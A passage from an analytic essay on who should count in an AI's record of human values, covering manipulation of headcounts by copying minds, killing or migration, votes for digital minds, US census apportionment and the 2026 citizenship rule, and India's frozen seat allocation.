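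The reader's other suggestion was to count goals. The first person with a given goal would count in full, the next for a tenth, the next for a hundredth, and so on, so that no number of copies could add up to more than 10/9 of a person. This would stop Dr. Evil, but it would also discount ordinary people who share a goal. A billion of them would together count for about 1.11 people, barely more than one person whose goal nobody else shares. Other readers pointed out that discounting similar minds might leave Judaism, Christianity and Islam each counting as one person. One reader compared the idea to an election with one vote per party, and another asked whether identical twins who grow up together should count for slightly less than two strangers.

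The mistake, I think, lies in measuring similarity rather than asking where it came from.

Two people who reach the same view separately could each have reached a different one, whereas Dr. Evil's copies agree because one man decided that they would. A rule based on how the agreement arose can discount the copies without discounting twins or Catholics.

Today's AI systems are already hard to count. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which is about legal liability, asks whether seventeen instances of Anthropic's model Claude are one agent or seventeen. It proposes looking for coherent bundles of beliefs and desires, and by that test Dr. Evil's archive might well count as one agent. But copying an AI can mean copying the model's weights alone, the weights with their instructions, or a whole conversation so far. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) treats the question as unsettled and leaves open that a single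 language model could host several minds of different kinds.

### Killing rivals and counting allies

People can change a headcount without brain scanning. In *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, Baum (2024) sorts the possible manipulations by whether they change the rules for recording values or work within them. The examples in the table are Baum's.

| | Changing the rules | Working within the rules |
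|---|---|---|
| Standing | Count only allies | Kill rivals |
| Measurement | Ask loaded questions | Force rivals to assimilate |
| Aggregation | Gerrymander | None, since Baum treats any change to the sums as a change of rules |

Designers can count only their allies without appearing to cheat, because several rules about standing (whose values are counted) are ethically defensible. They can work out which rule gives the result they want and then defend it on principle. Baum compares this to American arguments over statehood for the District of Columbia, where each party's position matches its electoral interest.

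"Manipulation" here means anything that shifts society's combined values in the direction the person responsible wants, including good things such as teaching ethics or campaigning for women's right to vote. Some other standard is therefore needed to identify the bad manipulations, because a rule that counts everyone alive can't do it. Under that rule, the record no longer has to include a murder victim's values, so the count is as accurate after the murder as before. The objection to the murder has to come from the law or from some other moral theory.

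In one of Baum's examples, country C1 spends its money on AI research and country C2 spends its money on weapons. C1 builds a powerful AI first and, with good intentions, has it follow the values of all living humans. C2 then kills everyone in C1, so the AI follows the values of C2, even though C2 lost the race to build it. Baum also worries that an attacker might miscalculate. Governments planned for nuclear war for decades before anyone discovered that the smoke could cause a nuclear winter, which would endanger the attacker too.

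The example depends heavily on there being only two countries. Suppose C1 and C2 each have 4% of the world's people. If C2 killed everyone in C1, its share would rise from 4% to 4.2%. To reach half, it would have to kill 92 of every 100 people alive. A country with an army that strong could more easily seize the AI, or threaten to. The incentive is much stronger when the record covers a few rival groups. In a country split 55 to 45, the smaller group becomes the majority if it kills or drives out a fifth of the larger one.

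Baum's argument about past killings is stronger because it doesn't depend on anyone's future plans. Indigenous peoples were once the only inhabitants of the Americas and are now a small minority there. Without the genocide against them, they would be far more numerous, perhaps a large majority. They also tend to value nonhumans and future generations more than other populations do. A record that counts everyone alive today gives those values less weight because many of the people who held them were killed, which Baum calls "might makes right".

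Nobody knows how large the correction should be. Baum acknowledges that diseases from Europe, Asia and Africa might have killed a great many people in the Americas even if every settler had been peaceful. To make the correction, designers would have to estimate the size of a population that never existed and guess what it would value after five more centuries. The non-identity problem also arises, since almost nobody now living in the Americas would have been born without the conquest. Still, Baum's argument shows that counting the living equally isn't neutral. Anyone who defends that rule has to defend it as simple or peaceful, and accept that it preserves the results of past violence.

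Less lethal methods can also change the headcount. Members of the Ku Klux Klan used violence to keep Black Americans from voting. Others have told rivals the wrong election day or refused employees time off to vote. Some governments have tried to influence who is born. Baum cites Israel's long-standing fertility policy, which aims partly to maintain a Jewish majority, and the many countries that have forcibly sterilised members of particular groups.

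### How quickly each method works

Births change a global headcount slowly. Suppose a group makes up 1.25% of humanity, about 100 million people, and grows by 3% a year while humanity as a whole grows by 0.8%. After ten years its share is

1.25% × (1.03 / 1.008)¹⁰ ≈ 1.55%

A decade of very large families would raise the group's share by 0.3 percentage points. If only adults count, the births would add nothing, because the oldest of the new children would be ten. At the same rates, the group would need about 32 years to double its share and about 170 to become a majority.

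Copying also works by doubling, but each doubling takes only as long as copying a file. Forty doublings turn one upload into 1.1 trillion. At two hours each, that takes a little over three days, provided there is enough hardware. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) point out in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that population growth that would take humans several centuries could happen within a fraction of one lifetime.

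If every person on Earth counts equally, a family that moves from India to Iceland counts for as much as before. But suppose the designers survey 1,000 people from each country and pool the answers. India has about 1.46 billion people and Iceland about 394,000, so each respondent represents about 1.46 million people in India and about 394 in Iceland. A resident of Iceland then counts about 3,700 times as much as a resident of India.

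Under that rule, people could gain influence over the record by moving to a less populous country. If 394,000 people left India for Iceland, India would lose 0.03% of its population, and the newcomers would supply half of Iceland's respondents. Secession would also increase a population's influence. In a record of 195 countries, each holds about 0.51% of the total, and if one split in two, the same people would hold 1.02%. People in disputed territories would have the same reason to seek recognition as a country, so whoever keeps the list of countries would have a good deal of power.

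Few families would emigrate to change a survey's results, but a government might split its country on paper or recognise a friendly territory, since either is much easier than moving people. Designers can remove the incentive to move or secede by weighting each country's answers by its population. If India and Iceland have the same number of respondents, each Indian respondent then counts about 3,700 times as much as each Icelandic one. The designers might still prefer to weight countries equally for diplomatic reasons, as in the United Nations General Assembly, where each state has one vote, but they should then expect arguments over what counts as a country.

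### Whether a freeze date helps

If designers announce a freeze date ten years away and promise to count everyone alive then, every faction has ten years to change who that will be. Births would make little difference in that time, as the sums above show, but killing, expulsion and copying could make a large one. Freezing the count on the day of the announcement is much safer, though people who expected it may have already acted.

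Killing someone after the freeze date removes them from the record only if nobody has recorded their values. A dataset would still contain the victim's answers, but a version of CEV that has to examine living minds would lose the victim, even if its list of names had closed years earlier. A freeze therefore protects people only if someone gathers their answers by the date it takes effect.

One reader of *Hacking the CEV for Fun and Profit* suggested using the population as it was when the idea of CEV first appeared, since nobody could have had children or killed anyone to influence a record that no one had yet proposed. Another would start with biological adults, and suggested also requiring that they were born before about 2005, then let that group's extrapolated wishes decide whom to add. To be safe, this reader would leave out people conceived through IVF at first, but others thought this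 would encourage prejudice against them for no real gain in security. The 2005 cut-off excluded only small children in 2010, but today it would exclude more than a third of humanity, including many adults.

The main objection to a past date came from a reader who asked why we should choose the population of 2000 rather than that of 1900. A count from 2000 favors the groups that grew fastest in the previous century. Using 1900 instead would favor the groups that did well before then, and every earlier date has the same problem. The reader asked what made Dr. Evil's gain less legitimate than the gains of these groups.

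Someone answered that Dr. Evil did it on purpose. Societies treat deliberate acts differently from accidents, they argued, so intentional changes shouldn't count, whether made by cloning, birth control or murder. A third reader replied that nobody really believes this, since no one proposes adding a few million Carthaginians to the count to make up for those Rome killed. The defender then narrowed the claim, saying that Rome wasn't trying to influence CEV and that people collectively forgive crimes after enough time, so in effect it is too late to correct for ancient ones.

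The defender also compared the record to an inheritance. An heir who kills another heir after the rich relative has died usually loses his share. If he kills the other heir before the relative dies, and the will makes no exception, he keeps what he gains. Children born to an heir after the relative's death split that heir's share and take nothing from the others. On this model, Dr. Evil's copies would split his single share if he made them after the freeze date, but each could claim a full share if he made them earlier and the rule didn't mention copies.

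These replies deal well with incentives but badly with fairness. If the aim is only to stop people from gaming the count, the day before anyone proposed the record is a better cutoff than 1900. It is the latest date that nobody could have gamed, and going further back adds no protection and leaves out more of the living. But if the aim is to give each group the share it deserves, no past date will do. Time-barring is particularly weak here because it rewards whoever committed a crime long enough ago, which is what Baum objects to, and because the people who have forgotten the crime are usually the winners' descendants.

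Designers could also choose a past date because of the results it gives. Europe had about 22% of the world's people in 1950 and has about 9% now, while Africa has gone from about 9% to about 19%. Moving the date within living memory therefore shifts far more weight than ten years of large families could. Designers can at least justify a date tied to the first proposal without mentioning who gains.

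Backdating also has practical problems. About two in five people now alive were born after 2000, and a count from that year would leave them all out. It would include more than a billion people who have since died, most of whom were never asked about their values. Designers could instead survey the living and weight each group by its share of the population in 2000, but they would have to choose whether to group people by nation, religion or something else, and each choice would favour some people over others.

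Discounting deliberate changes avoids some of these problems, because it keeps today's population and removes only the tampering. It would work against Dr. Evil but not against the scientist with a trillion branches, who meant no harm. It would also be hard to apply to ordinary births, because parents have children for many reasons, and a government that pays for larger families may want workers and soldiers as well as influence over an AI.

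The designers also have to write any such discount into the rule before the attack. One reader proposed that the AI commit to deleting the clones of anyone who had copied himself a trillion times, since the threat would deter people and leave humanity better off. Wei Dai asked whose values would determine what counts as better off, given that Dr. Evil's copies would hold 99% of the weight by the time the AI worked out what to do. The reader conceded the point. Hubinger's first stage has the same weakness if the copies exist when it begins, because they would vote on who counts as human.

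### Voters who can copy themselves

Freezing a record of human values at a set date can keep out copies of minds made later. But if later generations may revise the record, they will eventually have to decide whether to admit digital minds, meaning AI systems or uploads with experiences or interests of their own. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) describes such minds as largely hypothetical for now. If they ever have standing, Baum notes, making more of them could be as simple as copying software onto new hardware.

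In Cato Unbound's *Much Ado about Robots* (2018), the law professor Ryan Calo describes what he calls the Copy or Vote Paradox. He imagines an AI that wakes up in the United States and demands its rights, including the right to vote and the right to have children, which the Supreme Court has called a basic civil right. The AI reproduces by copying itself instantly, and it wants to make as many copies as it likes and have each of them vote at once. Each demand sounds reasonable alone, but granting both would end democracy. Calo thought the puzzle could wait because he put human-level AI at least a century away, an estimate that now looks too long.

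*Artificial Persons* (2026) traces the problem to "one person, one vote", which works only if we can tell how many persons there are. We nearly always can with humans, but there may be no clear answer for a system that can copy itself at will and merge back with its copies.

Denying all digital minds a vote would avoid the paradox, but it could be seriously unjust. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) imagines Emma, an AI with a mind much like an ordinary adult's, who must live under laws and economic arrangements she has no say in. Yet *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that some rights for digital people could make a takeover easier by giving them more legitimate power. The public may be divided too. In *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of experts, the median forecast was that 30% of citizens would favour civil rights for digital minds beyond basic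 protection from harm.

Shulman and Bostrom suggest testing whether a restriction on digital minds is mere prejudice by asking whether we would accept it for humans with the same abilities. They argue that if people could duplicate themselves, we would surely change our constitutions so that elections didn't go to whoever could afford the most "voting-clones". One way would be to make people share their vote with their copies. If that would be fair to humans, it may also be fair to digital minds.

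Bostrom and Shulman's later *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023) argues that equal votes can't survive unchanged if anyone is free to manufacture loyal supporters in bulk. Society would have to alter the voting rule or control who may create such minds. They still count each copy's experience in full. In their view, running the same conscious program twice produces twice as much experience, so a trillion suffering copies would be a catastrophe even if they shared a single vote. A record could therefore protect every copy's welfare while giving the copies as a group very little influence over everyone else.

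The great advantage of sharing votes is that nobody has to decide whether two copies are two people. Dr. Evil and all his copies get one vote between them. A contributor to *Ideas wanted*, a LessWrong discussion about democracy among uploaded minds, proposed the same rule and would apply it to human children too. A couple with three children would then have two votes among five people, or 0.4 each, while a childless neighbour would keep a full vote. This is the reverse of Demeny voting, and most parents would hate it. It also wrongly treats children as copies of their parents.

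Digital copies may also diverge. After thirty years of separate work and friendships, two uploads of the same woman could disagree about nearly everything, and giving each of them half a vote would begin to resemble Emma's situation. Another contributor suggested that new copies should wait for a vote until they have grown apart, much as children wait 18 years. But someone who can design minds can make them differ in every way except how they vote. A waiting period also doesn't reduce the number of votes, so Dr. Evil would still eventually get his trillion votes.

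Anyone who wants mature copies to have full votes must therefore limit how many copies people can make. Such a limit would be hard to enforce. One contributor compared enforcing it to enforcing copyright, and thought that a licensing system for minds would end free software and any hardware outside government control. Bostrom and Shulman likewise expect that society would have to monitor privately owned computers capable of running digital minds.

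## The United States census and the division of seats

People fought over headcounts long before anyone imagined copying a mind, and the United States census is the best-documented case. Every ten years the Census Bureau counts the residents of each state. These counts determine how many of the 435 seats in the House of Representatives each state gets, a division called apportionment. A state's seats also count towards its votes in the Electoral College, which chooses the president. Federal agencies use census figures to distribute about $2.8 trillion a year, according to The Independent's *Democrats say citizenship question could derail census test*.

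### How a count becomes seats

Proportional shares rarely come out as whole numbers. After the 2020 census the average House district had about 761,000 people, so a state of 2.6 million had earned 3.4 seats, and somebody has to decide what happens to the 0.4. Under the method that Congress adopted in 1941, every state gets one seat, and the other 385 go out one at a time. Each goes to the state with the highest priority value:

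priority value = P / √(n(n+1))

P is the state's population and n is the number of seats it already holds.

Suppose states A and B hold three seats each. Each state's priority value for the next seat is its population divided by √12, or about 3.464. A has 2.60 million people and a priority value of about 750,600, while B has 2.35 million people and a value of about 678,400, so A gets the next seat. If the count leaves out 300,000 of A's residents and 10,000 of B's, A's value falls to about 664,000 and B's to about 675,500, and B gets the seat instead.

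The square root comes from a test of fairness between states. If A takes the seat in the first case, its four districts have 650,000 people each and B's three have about 783,000, which is 1.21 times as many. If B takes it, A's districts have 1.48 times as many people as B's. The first gap is smaller, so A should have the seat. More generally, if A holds a seats and B holds b, A should get the next one when

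(P_B / b) ÷ (P_A / (a+1)) < (P_A / a) ÷ (P_B / (b+1))

Rearranging this gives P_A² / (a(a+1)) > P_B² / (b(b+1)), and taking square roots gives the formula.

If a rule removed the same share of people from every state, all the priority values would shrink by the same proportion and no seat would move. An exclusion can move seats only when the excluded people make up a larger share of some states' populations than of others'. In the example, A loses 11.5% of its count and B loses 0.4%. Because seats are indivisible, a small difference in the count may move a seat or have no effect. In 2020 New York, with more than 20 million people, lost a seat it would have kept with 89 more residents.

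### Whom the rule counts

The original Constitution based each state's share of House seats on its free residents plus three fifths of its enslaved residents, excluding "Indians not taxed". The 1790 census counted about 455,000 free and 293,000 enslaved people in Virginia, and about 431,000 free and fewer than 4,000 enslaved people in Pennsylvania. At one seat for every 33,000 people under this formula, ignoring fractions, Virginia received 19 seats and Pennsylvania 13. If the formula had included only free people, each state would have received 13.

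Enslaved Virginians could not vote, so counting them gave six more seats to the people who enslaved them. Counting a larger fraction would have given slaveholders more power without making enslaved people any freer. Slaveholding states had wanted to count enslaved people in full, while opponents of those states had wanted to leave them out.

The Fourteenth Amendment of 1868 replaced the fraction with "the whole number of persons in each State", still leaving out Indians not taxed. This raised the South's count further. By the early 1900s the Southern states had stopped most Black citizens from voting, so white Southerners gained even more representation from counting them than slaveholders had under the three-fifths clause. The amendment penalizes states that deny men the vote by cutting their seats, but Congress has never imposed this penalty.

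A similar dispute concerns districts within a state. In *Evenwel v. Abbott* (2016), two Texans objected that the state's senate districts had roughly equal populations but unequal numbers of eligible voters. The gap between the largest and smallest districts was about 8% by population and more than 40% by eligible voters. Some districts had many more children and noncitizens, so each voter there had more influence. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that Texas could count everyone, partly because a representative serves residents who can't vote, such as children. The Court did not decide whether a state could count only eligible voters.

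Even the words "in each State" can be disputed. The Census Bureau's *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026), the proposed rule for the next count, states that before 1970 the Bureau almost never assigned federal personnel stationed overseas to a state. During the Vietnam War it began counting soldiers abroad in their home states. It did so again in 1990, along with civilian defence employees, and the change moved a seat from Massachusetts to Washington. Massachusetts sued and lost. In *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992), the Supreme Court said that usual residence can include "some element of allegiance or enduring tie to a place". The Bureau now relies on those words to remove people from the count, though the Court used them to uphold a decision to add people.

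### When Congress ignored the count

The 1920 census was the first to show that most Americans lived in towns and cities. Rural states stood to lose seats, and Congress failed to pass an apportionment law, the only time it has not reapportioned seats after a census. Some members complained that the Census Bureau had counted in January, when many farmhands were in the cities for the winter. Others wanted to leave immigrants out of the count. The complaint about farmhands may have had some merit, but it was a poor reason to keep using the 1910 figures.

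The old division of seats lasted until the elections of 1932. By 1930 each of California's 11 representatives had about 516,000 constituents, nearly twice the national average, and the next apportionment gave the state 20 seats. Under a 1929 law, reapportionment is now automatic unless Congress acts to change it. Some other countries have deliberately kept using old census counts for much longer.

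### Choosing the method

The formula itself decided a seat in 1941. The earlier method divided a state's population by n + ½ instead of √(n(n+1)). The two divisors are almost the same, but the newer one is slightly kinder to small states. After the 1940 census, the last seat lay between a seventh for Arkansas and an eighteenth for Michigan:

| | Population in 1940 | Value under the old method | Value under the new method |
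|---|---|---|---|
| Arkansas | 1,949,387 | 299,906 | 300,797 |
| Michigan | 5,256,106 | 300,349 | 300,471 |

Arkansas was safely Democratic and Michigan leaned Republican. Democrats controlled Congress and changed the method. In the House, Republicans voted against the change and Democrats voted for it, except those from Michigan. Mathematicians had respectable arguments for both divisors, but the vote suggests that politicians were influenced by which state would gain.

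A plan to use sampling in the 2000 census caused a bigger fight. The 1990 census had missed about 4 million more people than it had counted twice or by mistake, and it had missed Black residents at an especially high rate. For 2000, the Bureau planned to visit only a sample of the households that had not replied, then correct the remaining errors with a large follow-up survey. Because the census tended to miss people in Democratic areas, most Democrats supported the plan and most Republicans opposed it. The Republican-led House sued, and in 1999 the Supreme Court ruled five to four that the Census Act forbids sampling for apportionment. The Court did not decide whether the Constitution also forbids it. The last regulations from the plan stayed on the books until January 2026, according to The Census Project's *Rule Change on Releasing Decennial Census Population Information* (2026).

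When nobody at an address replied and no neighbour could help, the Bureau used imputation, which means copying the missing information from a similar household nearby. In 2000 this added about 1.2 million people to the count. It raised North Carolina's population by 0.4% and Utah's by 0.2%, which was enough to give North Carolina a seat that Utah would otherwise have won. Utah sued, and in *Utah v. Evans* (2002) the Supreme Court sided with the Bureau. According to *Trump Administration Moves to Redefine Who Counts for Congressional Representation* (2026), in the conservative outlet PJ Media, the Court reasoned that the Bureau had tried to reach every household, the method affected a tiny part of the population, the alternative was a less accurate count, and manipulation was unlikely.

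Those reasons are sensible, but the difference between imputation and sampling is one of degree. With both, the Bureau uses information about people it has counted to estimate those it hasn't. The Florida Attorney General now argues that the census should not use any statistical methods, and objects in particular to how the Bureau filled gaps in the 2020 data for "group quarters" such as dormitories, nursing homes and prisons. If Florida wins, the Bureau will have fewer ways to include people who don't respond.

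### Questions that keep people from answering

In March 2018 the first Trump administration announced that the 2020 census would ask whether each person was a citizen, saying it needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act. Critics suspected that it wanted to help states draw districts based on the number of adult citizens, an option that *Evenwel* had left open but that requires knowing where those citizens live. A Republican redistricting expert had argued that such districts would benefit Republicans and non-Hispanic whites (Schneider, 2026, *Millions wouldn’t be counted and race & ethnicity data wouldn’t be gathered*). In June 2019 the Supreme Court rejected the official explanation as "contrived", and the administration dropped the question the following month.

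It is harder to say how many people the question would have deterred. Matt Barreto, a political scientist whose research formed part of the legal fight, found a large drop in responses among Latino and immigrant households. In Jefferson Public Radio's *Trump wants to change who counts in the 2030 Census* (2026), he estimates that the question would have cost California at least two House seats. In 2019, the Bureau randomly assigned about 480,000 households a form with or without the question. It found no significant difference in overall response, though the question lowered response in some areas with many noncitizens or Hispanic residents. Barreto's claim that the question would reduce responses is therefore credible, but his seat estimate is doubtful because the Bureau recovers some of the loss by sending interviewers to households that don't reply.

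Interviewers can't recover people whom a household deliberately leaves off its form. Barreto says that some families of mixed legal status did this in 2020, even though the form didn't ask about citizenship. If so, publicity about the proposed citizenship question caused some of the undercount by itself.

### Who the 2020 census missed

The Bureau checks each census with a Post-Enumeration Survey. After the 2020 count, interviewers working separately from the census visited a sample of about 161,000 housing units and asked who lived there on census day. Staff then looked for each person in the census records.

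Suppose the survey finds 800 people in an area and 720 of them are also in the census. The census seems to have reached 90% of the population. If it has 900 valid records for the area, the true population is about 900 / 0.9 = 1,000, so the census missed about 100 people. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by tagging one catch and checking what share of the next catch is tagged.

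These are the Bureau's estimates of net error, with a minus sign for an undercount:

| Group | 2010 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| American Indians and Alaska Natives on reservations | −4.9% | −5.6% |
| Hispanic residents | −1.5% | −5.0% |
| Black residents | −2.1% | −3.3% |
| Children under five | −0.7% | −2.8% |
| Non-Hispanic white residents | +0.8% | +1.6% |
| Asian residents | 0.0% | +2.6% |

The national total had an estimated error of only about a quarter of one percent, even though the census failed to record some 18.8 million people properly. Duplicates, other mistakes and imputed people offset most of this shortfall. The census may count people with second homes twice, for example, and miss a farmworker who shares a crowded flat.

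The survey probably understates the undercount for some groups, because its estimates rely on the assumption that people the census missed are no harder for the survey to find than anyone else. A grandmother who forgets to list a baby on the census form may also forget to mention the baby to an interviewer. The census has no minimum age, but when the Bureau estimated the number of young children from records of births, deaths and migration instead of the survey, it put the undercount of children under five at 5.4%, about twice the survey's figure.

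Nobody can say how much of the rise in the Hispanic undercount came from the citizenship fight, because the pandemic also disrupted the fieldwork and the administration ended it early. But the errors were large enough to matter for seats. Minnesota won the 435th seat, which New York missed by 89 people. The survey suggests that the census overcounted Minnesota by 3.8%, or about 200,000 people, and undercounted Florida by 3.5% and Texas by 1.9%. The 1999 ruling bars the Bureau from using these estimates to correct the apportionment.

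### The rule proposed in September 2026

On 10 September 2026 the Bureau published its proposal for the 2030 census. Only citizens and permanent residents (green card holders) would count towards a state's seats. The Bureau would leave out immigrants without legal status, foreign students, temporary workers, refugees and people with asylum. In 2020 it counted foreign citizens living in the country but not those visiting. Latina Lista's *From 1790 to 2030, the Census Counted Everyone* (2026) reports that no earlier census had left anyone out because of immigration status, and that the Bureau would still publish separate population figures for distributing federal money.

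The California Attorney General estimates that the rule would remove about 16.1 million people from the count, including some 3 million Californians. That is the population of 21 average House districts, but far fewer than 21 seats would move, because every state's count would fall. California's count would fall by more than 7.5%, compared with a little under 5% for the country.

Excluding unauthorised immigrants from the count may not favour Republicans as clearly as the politics suggest. Roll Call's *Census overhaul proposed by Trump administration could reshape Congress* (2026) cites a Pew estimate that doing so in 2020 might have cost California, Florida and Texas a seat each, to the benefit of Alabama, Minnesota and Ohio. The demographer Robert Warren recalculated the apportionment for every census since 1980 without unauthorised immigrants, and told The Texas Tribune (2025) that too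 few seats would have moved to make any difference. Both calculations still count temporary visa holders. A New York Times analysis of excluding them as well, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump's Census Proposal Could Cut Seats From Red States* (2026), found that it could cost Texas a seat and might not help Republicans at all.

The proposal would also change where everyone else is counted. A person's usual residence would be the place where they lawfully spent the most days between 3 January and 1 April, and it would have to match their tax records. Retirees who winter in Florida could therefore be counted there even if they spend most of the year in Ohio. Talking Points Memo's *Former Census Directors Issue Rare Rebuke of Controversial Rule* reports that six former Bureau directors, who served under presidents of both parties, warned that the address on a tax form may be a post office box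 or an accountant's office. The Coalition on Human Needs, an advocacy group, estimates that the tax test could leave out as many as 38 million people, whatever their immigration status, because many people on low incomes don't file a return. That is an upper limit, because the Bureau has not said which records it would accept or what it would do about people who have none.

The Bureau also has a practical problem, because it doesn't know the legal status of the people at an address when it sends out the form (Can We Still Govern?, *The 2030 Census is in Trouble*). It would have to ask them, which could deter them from replying, or match them against government and commercial databases. The ACLU (2026), a civil liberties group that opposes the rule, objects that the Bureau has neither explained nor tested how it would do the matching.

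### The argument over allegiance

Supporters point out that the census has never counted everyone who happens to be in a state. Eastman (2020), a conservative constitutional lawyer who defended an earlier attempt at exclusion before a House committee, noted that the Bureau leaves out tourists and diplomats. He also cited nineteenth-century rulings that tied the exclusion of "Indians not taxed" to membership of the political community. The Bureau adds the passage from *Franklin* and argues that people without permanent status lack "a sufficient tie and allegiance to the United States". Supporters also say the current practice is unfair, because noncitizens can't vote in federal elections and counting them gives more weight to the votes of the citizens who live near them. Missouri sued in January 2026, claiming that the practice had cost it a seat. It dropped the case after the Bureau published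 the proposal, according to Talking Points Memo's *Missouri Dismisses Hail-Mary Lawsuit to Gain More Political Power*.

Opponents rely mainly on the Fourteenth Amendment's phrase "whole number of persons". The ACLU adds that the amendment's drafters considered and rejected basing representation on citizens. It also argues that many of the people the rule would exclude have lived in the country for decades, own homes, and have children in American schools, so it is absurd to say that they have no enduring tie to it.

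The opponents' textual argument is much stronger. The amendment explicitly excludes one group, which suggests that its drafters knew how to write an exception when they wanted one. *Franklin* is also weak support for the other side. The Court allowed the Bureau to count a soldier in Germany as part of Ohio's population because of his tie to the state. That doesn't imply that a man who has lived in Ohio for twenty years can be left out of its count because he lacks a green card.

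The proposal also applies its allegiance test inconsistently. The Bureau would count permanent residents, who are foreign citizens. According to The Hans India's *Indian-American lawmakers oppose census plan*, a group of House Republicans led by Mary Miller wants to exclude them as well, which fits the argument from allegiance better. The September text left out some US nationals, such as people from American Samoa who owe allegiance to the United States without being citizens. The complaint about unequal votes is more serious, but it applies equally to children, and neither the Bureau nor Miller's group proposes to stop counting them.

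The Bureau extended an October deadline for public comment to 2 November and received nearly 150,000 comments. The Census Project's *Mayors, Businesses, Bishops, and Six Former Census Directors* (2026) lists 153 House Democrats against the rule and 45 House Republicans for it. Hands Off Our Census, a coalition that campaigns against the proposal, classified 88% of the comments as opposed. Because people chose whether to comment, that figure is little evidence of what the public as a whole thinks.

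By early December the Bureau had not published a final rule. Talking Points Memo's *The Census Bureau’s Eyebrow-Raising Justification for Sweeping 2030 Changes* describes leaked drafts that split the proposal into two rules, keep the main exclusions and the tax test, and add US nationals to the count. Opponents were preparing to sue, but courts normally wait for a final rule. In 2020 the Supreme Court declined to decide whether a similar exclusion was lawful, and President Biden cancelled it before the Court could revisit the question. The new exclusions may also be cancelled before the courts decide whether they are lawful. Marcum (2026), in *The Census Residency Requirements Proposed Regulation is Likely to Be Finalized*, thinks the next administration is most likely to undo the rule. That administration would take office in January 2029, with barely a year to redesign the count.

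### How far a value record resembles a census

The designers of a value record would also have to define their population in a few words, which would be as open to argument as "usual residence". "Everyone alive", for instance, doesn't settle whether to count a patient in a permanent coma. The choice of definition would usually have a more gradual effect than in the census, because an average has no last seat to win or lose. By the rule for coverage error, leaving out 5% of people who differ from the rest by 20 points moves an answer by only one point. But if an AI acts only when support passes a fixed threshold, one point may be enough to change what it does, just as 89 people were enough in New York.

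A record of humanity's values would probably face disputes over method too. It needs some way to handle people who don't answer, and weighting, imputation and stand-ins can each favour one group over another. Before they voted in 1941, members of Congress could work out which state each divisor method would help. A method will be easier to defend if designers choose it before they collect any answers, though people can often guess the result in advance, as both parties did with sampling.

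If a project weights each country by its whole population but interviews only adult citizens, children and migrants increase the country's weight while adult citizens supply all the answers, much as enslaved Virginians increased their owners' power under the three-fifths clause. Leaving children and migrants out of the weights would remove the adult citizens' unearned influence, but the project still wouldn't record what the people left out think.

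The 2026 proposal would stop the census from asking about race and ethnicity for the first time since 1790. This would directly affect a value record, because survey researchers use census figures to weight their samples. The Bureau says its smaller surveys can still ask, but many public commenters pointed out that those surveys depend on the census to correct their own samples. Without census data on race and ethnicity, researchers would find it harder to tell whether a record had missed Hispanic or Black Americans, and harder to correct for it.

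The comparison is weakest on what people stand to lose. Every House seat that Arkansas gains must come from another state. Values often overlap, and if nearly everyone wants clean water, adding another billion people to the record takes nothing from anyone on that point. People would have reason to fight only where their values conflict. Those fights could be fiercer than any over the census, though, because a permanently frozen record would have no later count to correct it, while the losers of an apportionment can try again in ten years. Rural states kept their extra seats through the 1920s but lost them after the 1930 census.

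## Frozen counts, settlement and birth policy

The American freeze of the 1920s happened because Congress couldn't agree on a law, but India froze its count on purpose. India still divides seats in the Lok Sabha, the lower house of its parliament, among the states by their 1971 populations, and in December 2026 parliament voted to keep doing so until 2051.

### India's seats

India's constitution originally allocated seats to states by population and required a new allocation after every census. In 1976 Indira Gandhi's government amended it to hold each state at its 1971 share until after the 2001 census. The government was pressing states to lower their birth rates, and without the freeze, states that succeeded would have lost seats to states that hadn't tried. Surya and Sriram (2026) point out in *Issues for Consideration* that parliament extended the freeze in 2001 to the first census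 after 2026, again to encourage population control. The government put its reason in writing, so the evidence of intent is unusually good.

Surya and Sriram also calculated how seats would be distributed in a house of about the present size based on the 2011 census. The last column below shows each state's 2011 population divided by its current number of seats.

| State | Seats now | Seats on 2011 population | People per seat now |
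|---|---|---|---|
| Kerala | 20 | 15 | 1.67 million |
| Tamil Nadu | 39 | 32 | 1.85 million |
| Uttar Pradesh | 80 | 89 | 2.50 million |
| Bihar | 40 | 46 | 2.60 million |
| Rajasthan | 25 | 30 | 2.74 million |

A resident of Kerala counts about 1.6 times as much as a resident of Rajasthan. Together, the southern states would lose 17 of their 129 seats.

It is doubtful that the freeze lowered birth rates. Fertility fell to about two children per woman in Kerala by the late 1980s and in Tamil Nadu a few years later, but Kerala's decline had begun well before 1976, and fertility later fell across the north too. The usual explanations are women's schooling and better health care. Few couples can have considered Lok Sabha seats when deciding how many children to have. At most, the freeze removed a reason for state governments to delay efforts to lower birth rates.

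In April 2026 Narendra Modi's government tried to end the freeze by proposing a house of up to 850 members, with seats divided according to the 2011 census. If the house had grown by half, Tamil Nadu would have gained about nine seats, but its share of seats would have dropped from 7.2% to 5.9%. The bill won a majority, 298 votes to 230, but failed because a constitutional amendment needed 352 (Patel, 2026, *What the delimitation fight means and why this time is different*).

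The version that passed in December gives every state 50% more seats, so each state's share stays the same. It passed by 363 to 166 in the lower house and 177 to 65 in the upper. Mint's *Rajya Sabha passes Delimitation Bill with 177 votes in favour* (2026) reports that the DMK, a party from Tamil Nadu, switched to supporting it after getting a written guarantee of the state's 7.18% share. A party from Odisha did the same after the government promised the state 32 seats, roughly 50% more than its current 21. At least 14 of the 28 state legislatures must still ratify the amendment. The ruling alliance governs 20 of the states, as Rediff's *Rajya Sabha seeks state ratification for women's quota* (2026) notes, and the first sittings are due on 7 December.

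The states that gain from the freeze now see it as their right. *Aryan vs Dravidian Fault Line* (DNA India, 2026) describes a resolution that Tamil Nadu's chief minister put to the state assembly earlier in 2026, demanding that the present shares become permanent. The freeze's original purpose has nearly gone, since Indian women now have about two children each on average. The remaining argument is that it would be unfair for states to lose power because they did as the national government asked. Patel contrasts this with the principle that every citizen's vote should have equal weight, and finds a basis for both in the constitution.

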